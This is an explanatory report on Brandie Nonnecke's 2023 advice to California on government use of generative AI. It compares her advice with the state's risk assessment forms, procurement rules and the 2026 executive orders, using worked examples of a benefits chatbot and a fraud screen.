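# Brandie Nonnecke's work on responsible AI use in California state government

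## Nonnecke, the CITRIS Policy Lab and California's 2023 order on generative AI

Brandie Nonnecke is a technology policy researcher who founded the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2023, about six weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to study generative AI and prepare to use it, she sent the state written answers on how to do so responsibly. Her answers range from which uses an agency should avoid to how it should monitor a system after launch. California later wrote its own, separate guidelines on the same matters, and much of the interest in Nonnecke's advice comes from comparing it with what the state did.

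CITRIS, the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, is a University of California research institute, and the Policy Lab handles its work on law and public policy. According to CITRIS, Nonnecke and her colleagues have worked on harmful social media content, disinformation and the hacking of connected cars as well as AI, and the lab runs a fellowship program in technology policy.

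### Nonnecke's posts

While she ran the lab, Nonnecke taught at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy and was a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, according to NISO (2025), a standards organization that had booked her to speak at a conference. She had also held a fellowship in technology and human rights at the Harvard Kennedy School, a subject she returns to in her advice to the state.

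Nonnecke's one documented state office came later. CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board* reports that Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California State Assembly, appointed her to the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. She was appointed in the first weeks of 2025. The agency's *2024 Annual Report* already lists her as a member, and it was published on February 26, 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *California Privacy Protection Agency publishes first annual report*.

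By November 2025 Nonnecke had left Berkeley for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan AI policy group, and NISO listed her as senior director of policy there. She still held her seat on the California Privacy Protection Agency's board, since the chair announced at its November 7 meeting that she would not attend (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Rivas then appointed Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, to the seat. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, dates the appointment to December 2025 but announced it on January 12, 2026, in *Assembly Speaker's Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board* (2026). Smalley reported in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* that Ozer was replacing Nonnecke. In May 2026 Nonnecke's staff page at Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Brandie Nonnecke*, still listed her as senior policy director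 and all her Berkeley posts as former.

Nonnecke sent the state her advice in October 2023 as a university researcher, more than a year before she joined the privacy board. The board's main work is protecting consumers from businesses that misuse their data, not telling state departments how to use AI.

### Generative AI, automated decisions and what is at stake

Generative AI, which state documents shorten to GenAI, is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. An automated decision system is software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions about people. The two categories only partly overlap. A chatbot that explains how to renew a license is generative but makes no decisions about people. A program that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud may determine whether a family gets paid without generating any text.

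California law calls the second kind of program a "high-risk automated decision system" when it assists or replaces human discretionary decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", such as decisions on access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care. The definition took effect on January 1, 2024. The state adopted it in its *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) as a starting point for identifying dangerous uses of generative AI.

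Government use of AI carries special stakes because people usually cannot switch to another provider, as they could if they disliked a bank's chatbot. Someone who has lost a job, for example, has only one state unemployment office. In late 2020 California paused unemployment benefits for about 600,000 people with legitimate claims after automated fraud screening marked those claims as suspect. The unemployment system was already failing under pandemic demand. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who works with government agencies on AI, told state senators in February 2024 that California was one of 12 states still running unemployment insurance on a software language from 1959, and that the rate of timely payment had dropped from 97 percent before the pandemic to just above 50 percent. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

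At the same hearing, Michael Karanicolas, who directed a technology law institute at UCLA, argued that the public should hold government to a higher standard than companies on transparency, ethics and social responsibility, because government uses of AI affect human rights more.

The 2020 case also shows a limit of the policy that followed. The fraud screening was an automated decision system but not generative AI, so an order confined to generative AI would not have covered it.

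### What Executive Order N-12-23 required

Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023. It was an instruction to the state's own agencies, and it placed no duties on private AI companies except insofar as they wanted to sell to the state. The announcement, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California for the Progress of Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight provisions. Five of them bear directly on how departments use the technology:

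- **A report on benefits and risks.** Agencies had to identify the most significant beneficial uses of generative AI and explain the potential harms to communities, government and state workers. The deadline was November 5, 2023.
- **Purchasing guidelines.** Agencies had to issue general guidelines on buying generative AI, using it and training people for it. The order told them to build on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and on the NIST framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
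- **Pilots.** The state had to set up "sandboxes", closed test environments approved by its Department of Technology, and write guidelines for analyzing how a tool might affect vulnerable communities.
- **Training.** Agencies had to train state workers to use approved tools, and set criteria for judging what generative AI does to the state workforce.
- **A university partnership.** The state had to form a formal partnership with Berkeley and Stanford to evaluate the effects of generative AI on California, and hold a joint summit with them in 2024.

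The other provisions dealt with threats to the energy grid, cooperation with the Legislature and periodic review of existing regulations.

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) led the work. Its list of milestones, *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, shows that the work moved quickly for government, with some delays. The benefits and risks report came out in November 2023, as required. In it, the state promised usage guidelines for January 2024, but they came out in March. GovOps announced solicitations to vendors in January 2024 and signed partnerships by May. A report on preparing the workforce followed in July.

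### How the October 2023 response came about

Nonnecke was responding to an "engagement survey" dated September 27, 2023, in which the state asked outside experts twelve questions about what generative AI would be good for, what government should never do with it, how to recognize a high-risk use, and when to stop a pilot. Answers were due on October 13. Staff at the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology and the Office of Data and Innovation were to draw on them for the benefits and risks report. The state's deadline for the report was a little over three weeks later, which left staff little time to digest the advice.

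The reply, Nonnecke's *Executive Order on Generative AI* (2023), is dated October 16, three days after the deadline. Nonnecke signed the cover letter and offered herself as the contact for questions. She described the answers as responses collected from affiliates of the Policy Lab and of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, the university's large group of AI researchers, but named none of the contributors.

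The text reads as if several people filled it in under time pressure. One answer refers to Nonnecke in the third person and misspells her surname. Two others break off mid-sentence, one of them just as the contributors are about to tell the state what it "should carefully consider". The answer to the third question, on frameworks for sorting the uses of generative AI, is only a dash. These flaws don't make the advice bad, but they make it risky to take any single sentence as Nonnecke's personal view or to read much into what the contributors left out.

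Two works cited in the answers are safer evidence of Nonnecke's own views because she co-wrote them. One is a draft guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, with Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman, Dan Hendrycks and two others. The other is a paper with Philip Dawson on what algorithmic impact assessments mean for human rights.

When asked for further resources for the governor, the contributors listed four, including two from their own campus, Berkeley: the draft guide and DecodingTrust, a set of tests for the trustworthiness of language models that Berkeley faculty developed with outside collaborators. Both were relevant, and academics tend to recommend work they know, but the contributors had a stake in some of the tools they suggested to the state.

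Most of the advice concerns the practical steps of choosing, testing and monitoring a system. One recommendation, though, was about the order itself. The contributors wanted California to go through a similar process for other kinds of AI, including the machine learning that state departments were already using. With the benefits case in mind, this looks to me-

-as it might to anyone who remembers 2020--like the recommendation with the most at stake.

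### The state's report of November 2023

The state's report, the first major product of the order, sorts promising uses into six groups, including summarizing documents, translating public information, modernizing old computer code and finding patterns in large datasets. It then covers risks under seven headings from the NIST framework and an added eighth, effects on workers. Under each heading, it distinguishes risks that generative AI shares with older AI from those it makes worse and those it creates, such as presenting invented information as fact.

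They also set interim rules for state employees, who were to use only state-provided tools, keep residents' data out of free public chatbots, check output for accuracy and disclose when AI had generated content. The State of California required a human to review any AI-supported output that leads to a decision about program eligibility or the social safety net. Yet the same report gives fraud detection in health care claims or tax filings as an example of a good use, without mentioning what fraud screening had done to unemployment claims three years earlier.

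The Berkeley contributors and the state agreed on the main points. Both favored using generative AI for translation, simpler explanations and better customer service. They also wanted oversight to rise with risk, testing before launch, monitoring afterward and people checking the results. They differed on scope. The state's opening finding was that generative AI "necessitates a different state approach", but Nonnecke and the contributors wanted other forms of AI to get similar attention.

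The agreement is poor evidence of influence. In the survey, state staff had told respondents that they were already using risk frameworks from NIST and the European Union, so contributors who endorsed tiers of risk were endorsing an approach the state had largely chosen. Both documents also mention red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but the state linked its recommendation to a White House page from August 2023. It credited IBM's AI ethics framework with helping to shape its risk analysis.

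Neither Nonnecke nor the Policy Lab appears in the report, and its references include none of the four resources the contributors had recommended. One reference is a guide to AI risk and impact assessments hosted by Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which had worked with CITRIS on the draft risk guide, but this is only weak evidence that the reply influenced the report. The missing names don't show that state staff ignored the reply either, because staff acknowledged feedback from academia, industry and community groups only in general terms.

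### Other contact with the state

The formal partnership with Berkeley does not by itself show that the Policy Lab was involved, because Berkeley is a large university. When Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced the order, it named Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, but not the Policy Lab. Ho told the February 2024 hearing that the order required agencies to consult both universities and that the Stanford institute would co-sponsor the 2024 summit. CITRIS says the lab co-hosted a technology policy summit that drew policymakers, but does not connect that event with the governor's order.

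No known document shows that Nonnecke or the lab drafted the March 2024 guidelines, which the California Government Operations Agency publishes as the State of California's own. In 2025, Nonnecke and two lab affiliates, David Evan Harris and Jessica Newman, were among the initial reviewers of a draft state report on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, as CITRIS noted in *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report*.

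## Deciding which uses to allow and how risky they are

The answers that Nonnecke sent the state begin with five uses the contributors thought worth pursuing. Language models could translate state information and explain complicated subjects in simpler words, which would help in a state where many people speak Spanish or Mandarin. They could also tutor students of very different abilities, provide customer service for every state program, help train state workers and take over some of their simple tasks, and draft the repetitive parts of highly structured documents. The contributors thought the state could save millions of dollars this way, but showed no calculation.

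In most of these uses, someone can check the text before anyone relies on it. Customer service is an exception, because a resident may act on an answer right away. The contributors still favored it, so not all the uses they considered good are low-risk.

### The two uses the contributors opposed

The contributors advised the state not to generate images, video or voices of elected or appointed officials, or translate officials' voices into other languages. They gave the example of an Indian politician who used generative AI to deliver a speech in several of his constituents' languages. They called this promising but still advised against it, because synthetic media from real officials can confuse people about what is authentic. They expected the confusion to grow as bad actors used the same techniques to manipulate elections. Under this advice, a department could publish a Spanish text of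 the governor's speech but not a synthetic recording of the governor speaking Spanish.

They also wrote that government should "absolutely not" use generative AI to elicit or infer a person's private or sensitive information. They gave no reason. A plausible one is that people who decline to answer a question can't stop a model from guessing the answer from their other records.

The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) bars executive-branch staff from using generative AI for "spoofs or fraud", including deepfakes and impersonation. A video the governor has approved is arguably neither, so the ban may not cover the case that worried the contributors. For synthetic media in general, the state has leaned toward labeling. In March 2026, Newsom ordered the Department of Technology to issue guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video by July 28,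 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued Order on artificial intelligence procurement standards*.

The state protects private information mostly by controlling what staff put into AI systems. Staff may not enter personal or confidential information into systems that their organization has not approved. An earlier version of the rule, in a copy of the California State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* printed in February 2025, was broader in one respect because it barred staff from entering sensitive state data into any commercially available generative AI. Neither version prevents an approved system from inferring details such as a person's health or immigration status from ordinary records.

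### Grading the uses in between

For uses that are neither clearly fine nor clearly off limits, the contributors wanted tiers of risk, and they pointed the state to two models. The EU AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, sorts uses into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking that a system does what it is supposed to do, grades risk by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, so a modest harm that happens every day can matter as much as a severe one that almost never happens.

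The contributors wanted each tier to have its own requirements for assessing the risk, reducing it and being open about it. They also wanted the state to consult people inside and outside government when it graded particular uses.

State staff were already working from the NIST framework, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organization assigns responsibility, works out what a system is for and whom it could affect, tests it, and acts on the results. Each organization decides for itself how much risk is too much. The contributors called the framework "nascent" and thought it was unclear how to apply it to generative AI.

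The 2023 draft guide that Nonnecke co-wrote was an attempt to fill that gap. It is a "profile", a version of the NIST framework adapted to one kind of technology, in this case general-purpose AI such as large language models. It covers how to identify, evaluate and address the risks of these models, including those to public bodies.

General-purpose models are hard to rate for risk because the same model can do many jobs. The contributors gave health as an example. An agency might use a model for preventive care or for medical billing, and an assessment of "AI in health" could miss the problems of either. They therefore wanted each use assessed separately, and reassessed at regular intervals while the tool was in service. They argued that testing in a closed environment would not be enough, because a tool can produce unintended results once many people are using it.

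### What a human rights assessment adds

The contributors also asked the state to consider human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a project could affect people's rights that take into account the views of those affected. Unlike a security review, which starts with what could go wrong with an organization's systems, a human rights assessment starts with the people a project could affect, some of whom never use the system themselves.

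For this they drew on Nonnecke's paper with Philip Dawson, which Harvard's Carr Center published. Applying its argument to generative AI, the contributors warned that assessments are promising but can miss the risks they are meant to find if their scope or method is badly designed. For example, an agency that assesses only data leaks and outages will not learn that a benefits chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish. If the agency tests the answers but reports only an average, a tool that works well for most people can pass while failing the same small group every time. An assessment that misses such problems may be worse than none if it stops anyone from looking further.

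The contributors thought the state could "easily" build features of human rights assessment into the NIST framework and into the EU's conformity assessments, the checks a high-risk system must pass before sale. They didn't explain how, and "easily" seems optimistic because interviewing people who might lose a benefit takes longer than filling in a form.

### The state risk assessment form

California grades the risk of generative AI uses with the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The department first issued the form in January 2024, added questions that July, rebuilt it in February 2025 and revised it in August 2025. The state based the form on the NIST framework and its own technology manuals, according to the State of California's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package*.

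With some exemptions, a state body must complete the form whenever it buys, renews or builds a generative AI tool. It must also do so for a free tool if staff enter state data into it.

The chief information officer of the department that wants the tool completes Part 1. The officer names the product and model version, describes how staff do the work now and what the AI would change, ticks the types of data involved, and lists the planned safeguards. The information security officer then applies FIPS 199, a federal standard for rating the harm that would result from information being leaked, being altered or destroyed, or becoming unavailable. The security officer rates each of these three harms as low, moderate or high.

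Finally, the officers compare the tool with a table of data types and example uses, which in simplified form looks like this:

| Grade | Data and decisions | Example uses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No personal or confidential data, and either no decision depends on the output or an expert checks it against the source | Grammar correction, translation, spam filtering |
| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but the output feeds decisions in public programs, supports decisions without an expert check, or involves a critical or public-facing system | Chatbots, customer service, eligibility assessments for income assistance |
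| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety | Processing medical or financial records, setting water treatment ratios |

A tool's risk grade is the highest category that applies to it. A tool with a low security rating and a moderate use is still high risk if it processes confidential data.

The chief information officer and the information security officer both sign the form, and the department sends it to the Department of Technology whatever the risk grade. If the grade is low, the department can then go ahead with the purchase, although the Department of Technology may still step in. If the grade is moderate or high, the department must consult the Department of Technology before awarding a contract. It must also complete Part 2, which the corresponding officers at the agency above it have to sign. If the terms, scope or complexity of the AI change during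 the purchase in ways the consultation didn't cover, the department must submit its documents again, according to the State of California's *For moderate- and high-risk*.

Part 2 has 20 mandatory safeguards. For example, a person must verify the output, and public services must be able to continue if the system fails. The officers also explain how people will know they are dealing with AI and how someone can correct or appeal an error.

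California has adopted much of what the contributors proposed: risk tiers, heavier duties for riskier tools, and an assessment for each use. But it has not adopted several of their other proposals.

The most visible gap is that the form has no "unacceptable" tier at the top. The state sets out its prohibitions in the acceptable-use policy and among the Part 2 safeguards, which include bans on deepfakes and improper mass surveillance. A department's proposed use may therefore still be prohibited, but no risk grade rules it out by itself.

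The officers also mostly leave out probability, rating how bad a failure would be without estimating how often it might happen. They come closest when they count it in a tool's favor that an expert checks its output, since checking makes an uncaught error less likely.

A department does not have to consult anyone outside government about the risk grade, and completed forms are confidential. Since August 2025, its labor relations officer has had to review a copy, so effects on state workers get considered, but no similar review is required for the people a program serves.

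The form contains parts of a human rights assessment. In Part 2, officers state whether the system will make decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice, and whether it will affect a particular community. But they have already set the grade in Part 1, and these answers don't affect it, so a department can report that its tool decides who gets housing without having to change the grade.

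### The same model for two uses

Suppose, for example, that the state's unemployment office licenses a language model to draft answers in English and Spanish to questions about unemployment benefits. The model draws only on published rules. Staff remove names and claim details from each question before it goes to the model, and a trained employee checks each draft before sending it.

The assistant is moderate risk, because customer service and advice on regulations are among the form's moderate examples and the highest applicable category determines the rating. Judged by its data alone, it could be low risk, since it handles nothing personal and an expert reviews the output. Translation is also one of the form's low-risk examples. The assistant would become high risk if the office later let claimants type directly into it and they entered their Social Security numbers.

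Now suppose the office uses the same model to read claims and flag the ones that look fraudulent. This requires names, work histories and bank details, which makes the use high risk regardless of the other answers. If the office had assessed the model only once, for unemployment insurance as a whole, it would have had to give both uses the same risk rating.

The form distinguishes the two uses mainly by the data they involve. The contributors' approach would also consider how an error affects people. An employee will probably catch a wrong answer drafted by the assistant, but if not, a claimant might miss a deadline. A wrong fraud flag can stop the money a family lives on, as it did for many Californians in 2020. The probability of an error also matters. If the office screened a million claims and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would put 10,000 people with honest claims under suspicion.

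Both approaches rank the fraud screen as riskier, but they can give different results. If the office could remove everything traceable to a person from the claims, which would be hard, the screen would no longer use the personal data that made it high risk. The table lists eligibility assessments for income assistance as a moderate example, so the fraud screen could fall to the same grade as the assistant unless the security officer rated the possible damage as severe. A false flag would still hurt claimants just as much, even though their data would be safer.

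The contributors' advice on this case is unclear. They said government should never use generative AI to infer private information, but detecting fraud usually means inferring something a claimant has kept private, such as undeclared work. They probably didn't mean to rule out all fraud detection, but they didn't say which kinds would be acceptable.

### The burden of repeated assessments

An agency with dozens of small AI tools could reasonably object that repeatedly assessing every use, even of grammar checkers, creates a lot of paperwork. The California Department of Technology has partly addressed this with its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), a short form for everyday office software. It is 14 pages long, compared with 28 for the main form, and officers pick from 12 ready-made categories, such as summarizing public documents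 or writing spreadsheet formulas, each with suggested safeguards. According to the department's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025), the short form is meant to reduce departments' workload, and they can proceed with a purchase once they have submitted it.

Departments can't use the short form for personal or confidential data, automated decision systems, anything rated moderate or high risk, or uses that materially affect people's health, safety or welfare. The state kept the assessment but shortened it for the lowest-risk uses, which is a sensible way to use tiers. The short form saves less work for a department with many moderate-risk tools.

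The boundary between the two forms is also unclear. The grading table lists internal chatbots that give advice on processes as moderate risk. The short form reprints that table but also includes chatbots as a low-risk category, with explaining policy among the listed uses. A department with a policy chatbot for its staff could argue for either form, and using the shorter one would avoid a mandatory consultation.

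A department must file a new assessment form when it renews a tool or turns on features it hadn't described before, and state policy requires it to monitor risks continuously. In Part 2, officers also explain how they will check that the original grade still holds. These requirements mostly depend on someone noticing an event, so the contributors' request for reassessment at regular intervals would also have caught unnoticed changes.

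Nonnecke raised this point herself in July 2025, as a member of the state privacy board, when it discussed risk assessment rules for businesses that handle personal information. According to the transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), she asked about models that keep learning from what consumers type, and worried that such a model might gradually start using sensitive personal data to make decisions without anyone intending it. Neelofer Shaikh, an attorney for the agency, replied that businesses would have to review their assessments every three years and update them within 45 days of a material change.

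"For me three years seems like a pretty long time," Nonnecke said. She pointed out that a company that doesn't audit its model won't know that the model has begun to rely on personal data, so the 45-day rule may never apply. Shaikh answered that consumer complaints could count as a sign of material change. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, shared Nonnecke's concern that both the consumer and the company might miss a change if the company didn't look for it.

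Nonnecke was speaking only for herself here, unlike in the October 2023 response. The rules under discussion bind businesses, not state departments. A department that uses the state risk assessment form has no set date for reassessing a tool, not even a three-year deadline, unless it renews or changes the tool.

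## Buying, testing and monitoring an AI tool

The October 2023 answers contain little about purchasing paperwork and much more about what a vendor should have to prove, who should test a tool, and who should monitor it once the public depends on it. The State of California (2024) began with the paperwork, issuing its interim *GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* in March. The lasting rules are in chapter 2300 of the State Contracting Manual, *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures*, which the California Department of General Services rewrote in February 2025.

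### Requesting and approving a tool

The 2024 guidelines divided purchases into intentional and incidental ones. A purchase was intentional if the department set out to buy generative AI, as the unemployment office would if it asked vendors for a benefits assistant. It was incidental if the department set out to buy something else that turned out to involve generative AI, such as a public awareness campaign from a firm that drafts its posters with an image generator.

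For either kind of purchase, a department had to put one executive, usually the chief information officer, in charge of continuous monitoring. Its executives and purchasing team had to attend training, and it had to make sure staff understood the acceptable-use rules. For an intentional purchase, the department also had to identify the need first, talk with the employees who would use the tool, assess its risks, test it before launch, and set up a team to keep evaluating it.

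The chief information officer had to evaluate risk in both cases, but testing before launch was required only for intentional purchases. That was a weakness, because a chatbot bundled into a larger system can give wrong answers as easily as one bought on its own.

Chapter 2300 does not use the two terms. The buyer must get confirmation, which can be an email, from the department's chief information officer before going ahead, whether the buyer knows about the generative AI from the start or learns of it from a bid.

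The state has also loosened central control. In 2024, departments had to consult the Department of Technology on every generative AI purchase, but now they must do so only for moderate-risk and high-risk tools. For a low-risk tool, the purchasing department's chief information officer makes the decision and fills in the first part of the state risk assessment form. Nobody outside that department has to agree with the risk rating. This saves time on tools such as grammar checkers, but it makes an honest rating more important.

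The contributors wanted training materials that would teach state employees what the tools can do, how to use them and how to judge whether they work. The 2024 guidelines recommended training executives and legal, labor and privacy specialists first, then program and technical staff, then everyone else before they received the tools. Chapter 2300 requires only each department's designated purchasing contacts to complete the purchasing course, though the state encourages others involved in buying to take it. The chapter doesn't require the course for contract managers, although it makes them responsible for catching biased or invented output later.

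### What a vendor has to show

In the answers Nonnecke submitted, the contributors wanted any vendor of generative AI to "demonstrate it has adequately implemented red teaming", both before the state buys the tool and for as long as the state uses it. Testers of the benefits assistant, for example, might try to get it to invent a filing deadline or wrongly tell a sick claimant that she can't apply. Continuing this requirement after purchase makes sense because a vendor's update to its model can bring back a fault that an earlier test had ruled out.

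The contributors didn't say what would count as adequate. A vendor normally tests a model for all its customers and may never have tested it on California's unemployment rules. The contributors also told the state to do its own red teaming, which would help because state staff know which mistakes would hurt a claimant.

The state's purchasing rules are mainly about disclosure. Every written solicitation must include a standard clause on generative AI. Under the clause, bidders must notify the state in writing if they will deliver generative AI or use it in work that materially affects how a state system functions, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. This includes AI from subcontractors and other third parties, and a bidder who fails to disclose it may be disqualified.

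The disclosure clause doesn't require a vendor to show that its tool works well. For moderate- and high-risk tools, the department's chief information officer and the Department of Technology choose special contract terms case by case. An officer could presumably use those terms to demand red-teaming results, but neither the 2024 guidelines nor chapter 2300 mentions red teaming, though the state recommended it in its November 2023 report.

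### AB 13, an earlier attempt

California legislators had already considered asking vendors for more. AB 13, a 2021 bill by Assembly member Ed Chau, covered automated decision systems, whether generative or not. The original bill would have required contractors bidding to supply a high-risk system to submit an impact assessment. By the July 2021 hearing described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), the bill only required agencies to encourage bidders to submit one.

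In the assessment, a bidder would explain how the system turns its inputs into results, describe any independent tests for bias and inaccuracy, and list the ways the system might treat protected groups differently. The winning bidder's assessment would go to the Department of Technology, which could publish it with any trade secrets removed.

The case for the bill rested largely on failures elsewhere. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system running with little staff oversight wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud. When an algorithm cut people's Medicaid care in Arkansas, they couldn't challenge the cuts effectively because they couldn't find out what the cuts were based on. In California itself, programmers had coded state benefits policy incorrectly in the CalWIN system, and some people, including foster children, lost benefits they were due.

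Committee staff also cited two Berkeley professors, Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argue that when an agency buys a system that makes decisions, the vendor's design choices become public policy without the agency or the public having debated them. In their view, ordinary purchasing rules, which concern price, competition and value, don't reveal those choices.

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed even the voluntary version. Its members argued that bidders who skipped the assessment would be at a disadvantage, which would make it mandatory in practice, and that some companies would stop bidding. They objected that a company might have to admit in writing to possible civil rights violations. They also thought the definition of an automated decision system was too vague to apply, and wanted legislators to wait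 for the new California Privacy Protection Agency to write its rules.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff responded to the coalition's first objection that if optional assessments put some bidders at a disadvantage, the state could make them mandatory for all. To the second, they replied that a company that finds a discriminatory effect can fix it before bidding, which was one of the bill's purposes. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, and Chau agreed to narrow the definitions.

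Consumer Reports, by contrast, had wanted the earlier, mandatory version to be stricter. It asked that vendors report significant changes to their algorithms after a sale, that an independent body judge the assessments, and that the same rules apply to systems agencies build themselves. The first request resembles what the Berkeley contributors later proposed for red teaming.

The bill passed the Assembly by 52 votes to 16 and cleared one Senate committee by 8 to 3, but it never became law. The law that took effect in January 2024 included the bill's plan for a state inventory of high-risk systems but not its impact assessments. No known source shows that Nonnecke took a position on the bill. Its failure still matters for her advice because chapter 2300 applies only to generative AI, so a vendor selling a conventional fraud-scoring program doesn't have to disclose anything under that chapter.

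### The March 2026 order

On March 30, 2026, Newsom again addressed what vendors should show. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties (including unlawful surveillance).

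The Office of the Governor of California described this more boldly in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, which said the aim was to ensure that companies "demonstrate responsible policies" and meet rigorous privacy and security standards. The order calls only for recommendations on certifications that the state "may" add to its contracts. An attestation is also weaker evidence than the contributors wanted, since a company can truthfully describe its policy on bias without having tested whether the policy works.

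Newsom also asked for recommendations on keeping state contracts away from companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk and the state's chief information security officer thinks the label is improper, state departments are to get guidance on how to keep buying from it. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* that the order doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. A tool that a department has already bought can therefore stay as it is.

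It is unclear how far the state has carried this out. No certifications appear to have been published. The recommendations were due to the governor, not to the public, so the departments may have delivered them on time. But the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, lists guidelines, reports and pilots that resulted from the 2023 order, while for the March order it lists only what he had directed.

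The September order could be a step toward outside testing. It gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish criteria for organizations applying to become independent verifiers of AI models. Newsom also asked for advice on placing such verifiers inside the largest AI laboratories. They would examine the most advanced models for safety risks, which is quite different from checking whether a benefits assistant gives the right filing deadline.

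### Testing the benefits assistant

The contributors wanted outside experts and randomly chosen residents to test every pilot thoroughly before launch, looking for bugs, confusing screens and faulty reasoning. They also wanted the state to set risk thresholds for security, safety, rights and environmental sustainability. Staff would use a small trial in a protected environment to work out whether the tool would cross any of them at full scale, and whether effective remedies were possible and already in place.

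They didn't propose a number for any threshold. The environmental threshold would be especially hard to apply because a department can't know how much electricity a vendor's model uses unless the vendor reports it.

California's 2024 guidelines required a department making an intentional purchase to put time and money into testing before launch. Staff would try the tool, gather feedback and correct its output to reduce bias and inaccuracy. The guidelines also had departments ask whether a tool is accessible and culturally appropriate. They didn't set an error limit or call for outside experts or residents, and chapter 2300 doesn't either.

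Staff make useful testers, but they already know the benefit rules and may not notice a sentence that would confuse a claimant. Random residents would notice it, but few will have claimed unemployment benefits recently, and a small random group might include hardly anyone who would ask questions in Spanish. The unemployment office would probably do better to recruit claimants in each language.

Suppose the office tries out its benefits assistant on 1,000 questions and has decided to accept wrong drafts no more than 5 percent of the time. These numbers are invented:

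| Language | Questions | Wrong drafts | Error rate | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 10 | 2% | Yes |
| Spanish | 500 | 40 | 8% | No |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | Yes |

The assistant as a whole just meets the limit, but the Spanish service fails it and is wrong four times as often as the English one. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the Spanish result. If the true Spanish error rate were 5 percent, the office would expect about 25 errors in 500 questions and would see 40 or more well under one time in a hundred. A smaller trial would be much less informative. With 4 errors in 50 Spanish questions, the rate would again be 8 percent, but a service that exactly met the limit would do at least that badly about one time in four.

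The average also depends on the share of questions asked in each language. If nine out of ten real questions came in English, the overall error rate would drop to 2.6 percent even though the Spanish answers were no better.

The contributors didn't say that a tool must meet a limit separately in each language, but that seems a fair inference because they listed rights among the thresholds and wanted the state to use language models partly to serve people who don't speak English. On that reading, the office would keep the Spanish service in the protected trial, find the cause of the errors, fix it and test again with new questions. If no fix worked, the office shouldn't launch the service.

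It could launch in English alone in the meantime, but then English speakers would get quick answers while Spanish speakers waited on the phone. That is also unequal treatment, and the advice doesn't settle which is worse.

### Human supervision

The contributors described generative AI as often "overperforming and unreliable at the same time", and wanted constant human supervision. In the example, a trained employee checks every draft before it goes out. If employees caught nine in ten errors, claimants would receive only 1 wrong answer out of 500 in English and 4 out of 500 in Spanish, both far below 5 percent.

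So the office has to decide before the trial whether its limit applies to the drafts or to the answers people receive. If it counts only the answers sent, a poor model could go unnoticed because staff correct its errors. Expecting reviewers to catch nine in ten errors is also optimistic for Spanish unless the employee reads Spanish well. In English, where 49 drafts in 50 are fine, a reviewer may stop reading closely.

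The 2024 guidelines were looser than the contributors' view on this point, since they called for a "human in the loop" in many instances, but not all. The state risk assessment form is closer to that view because it requires a person to verify the output of any moderate- or high-risk tool.

### After launch

The contributors wanted the interface of every tool in use to warn people that generative AI can be biased and unreliable, and to include a button for reporting harmful or questionable answers for investigation. They also wanted staff to keep analyzing feedback from users and residents. Neither the 2024 guidelines nor chapter 2300 requires a reporting button.

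A button for reporting errors costs little to add, and it would catch some problems that testers hadn't thought of. But people can report only the errors they notice. A claimant who gets a polite, fluent answer with the wrong deadline has no reason to press the button until the payment fails to arrive. If few Spanish speakers report errors, the answers might be good, or some people might not understand a button labeled in English.

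This is why the contributors' other request, for regular performance checks, matters more. Every few months, the unemployment office could pull 500 answers in each language, have an expert mark them, and compare the error rates with those from the trial. That would show whether the Spanish service had become less accurate, even if nobody complained. The contributors also asked for constant monitoring to make sure a tool is used only for its intended purposes. Staff might, for example, start asking the benefits assistant which claimants looked dishonest.

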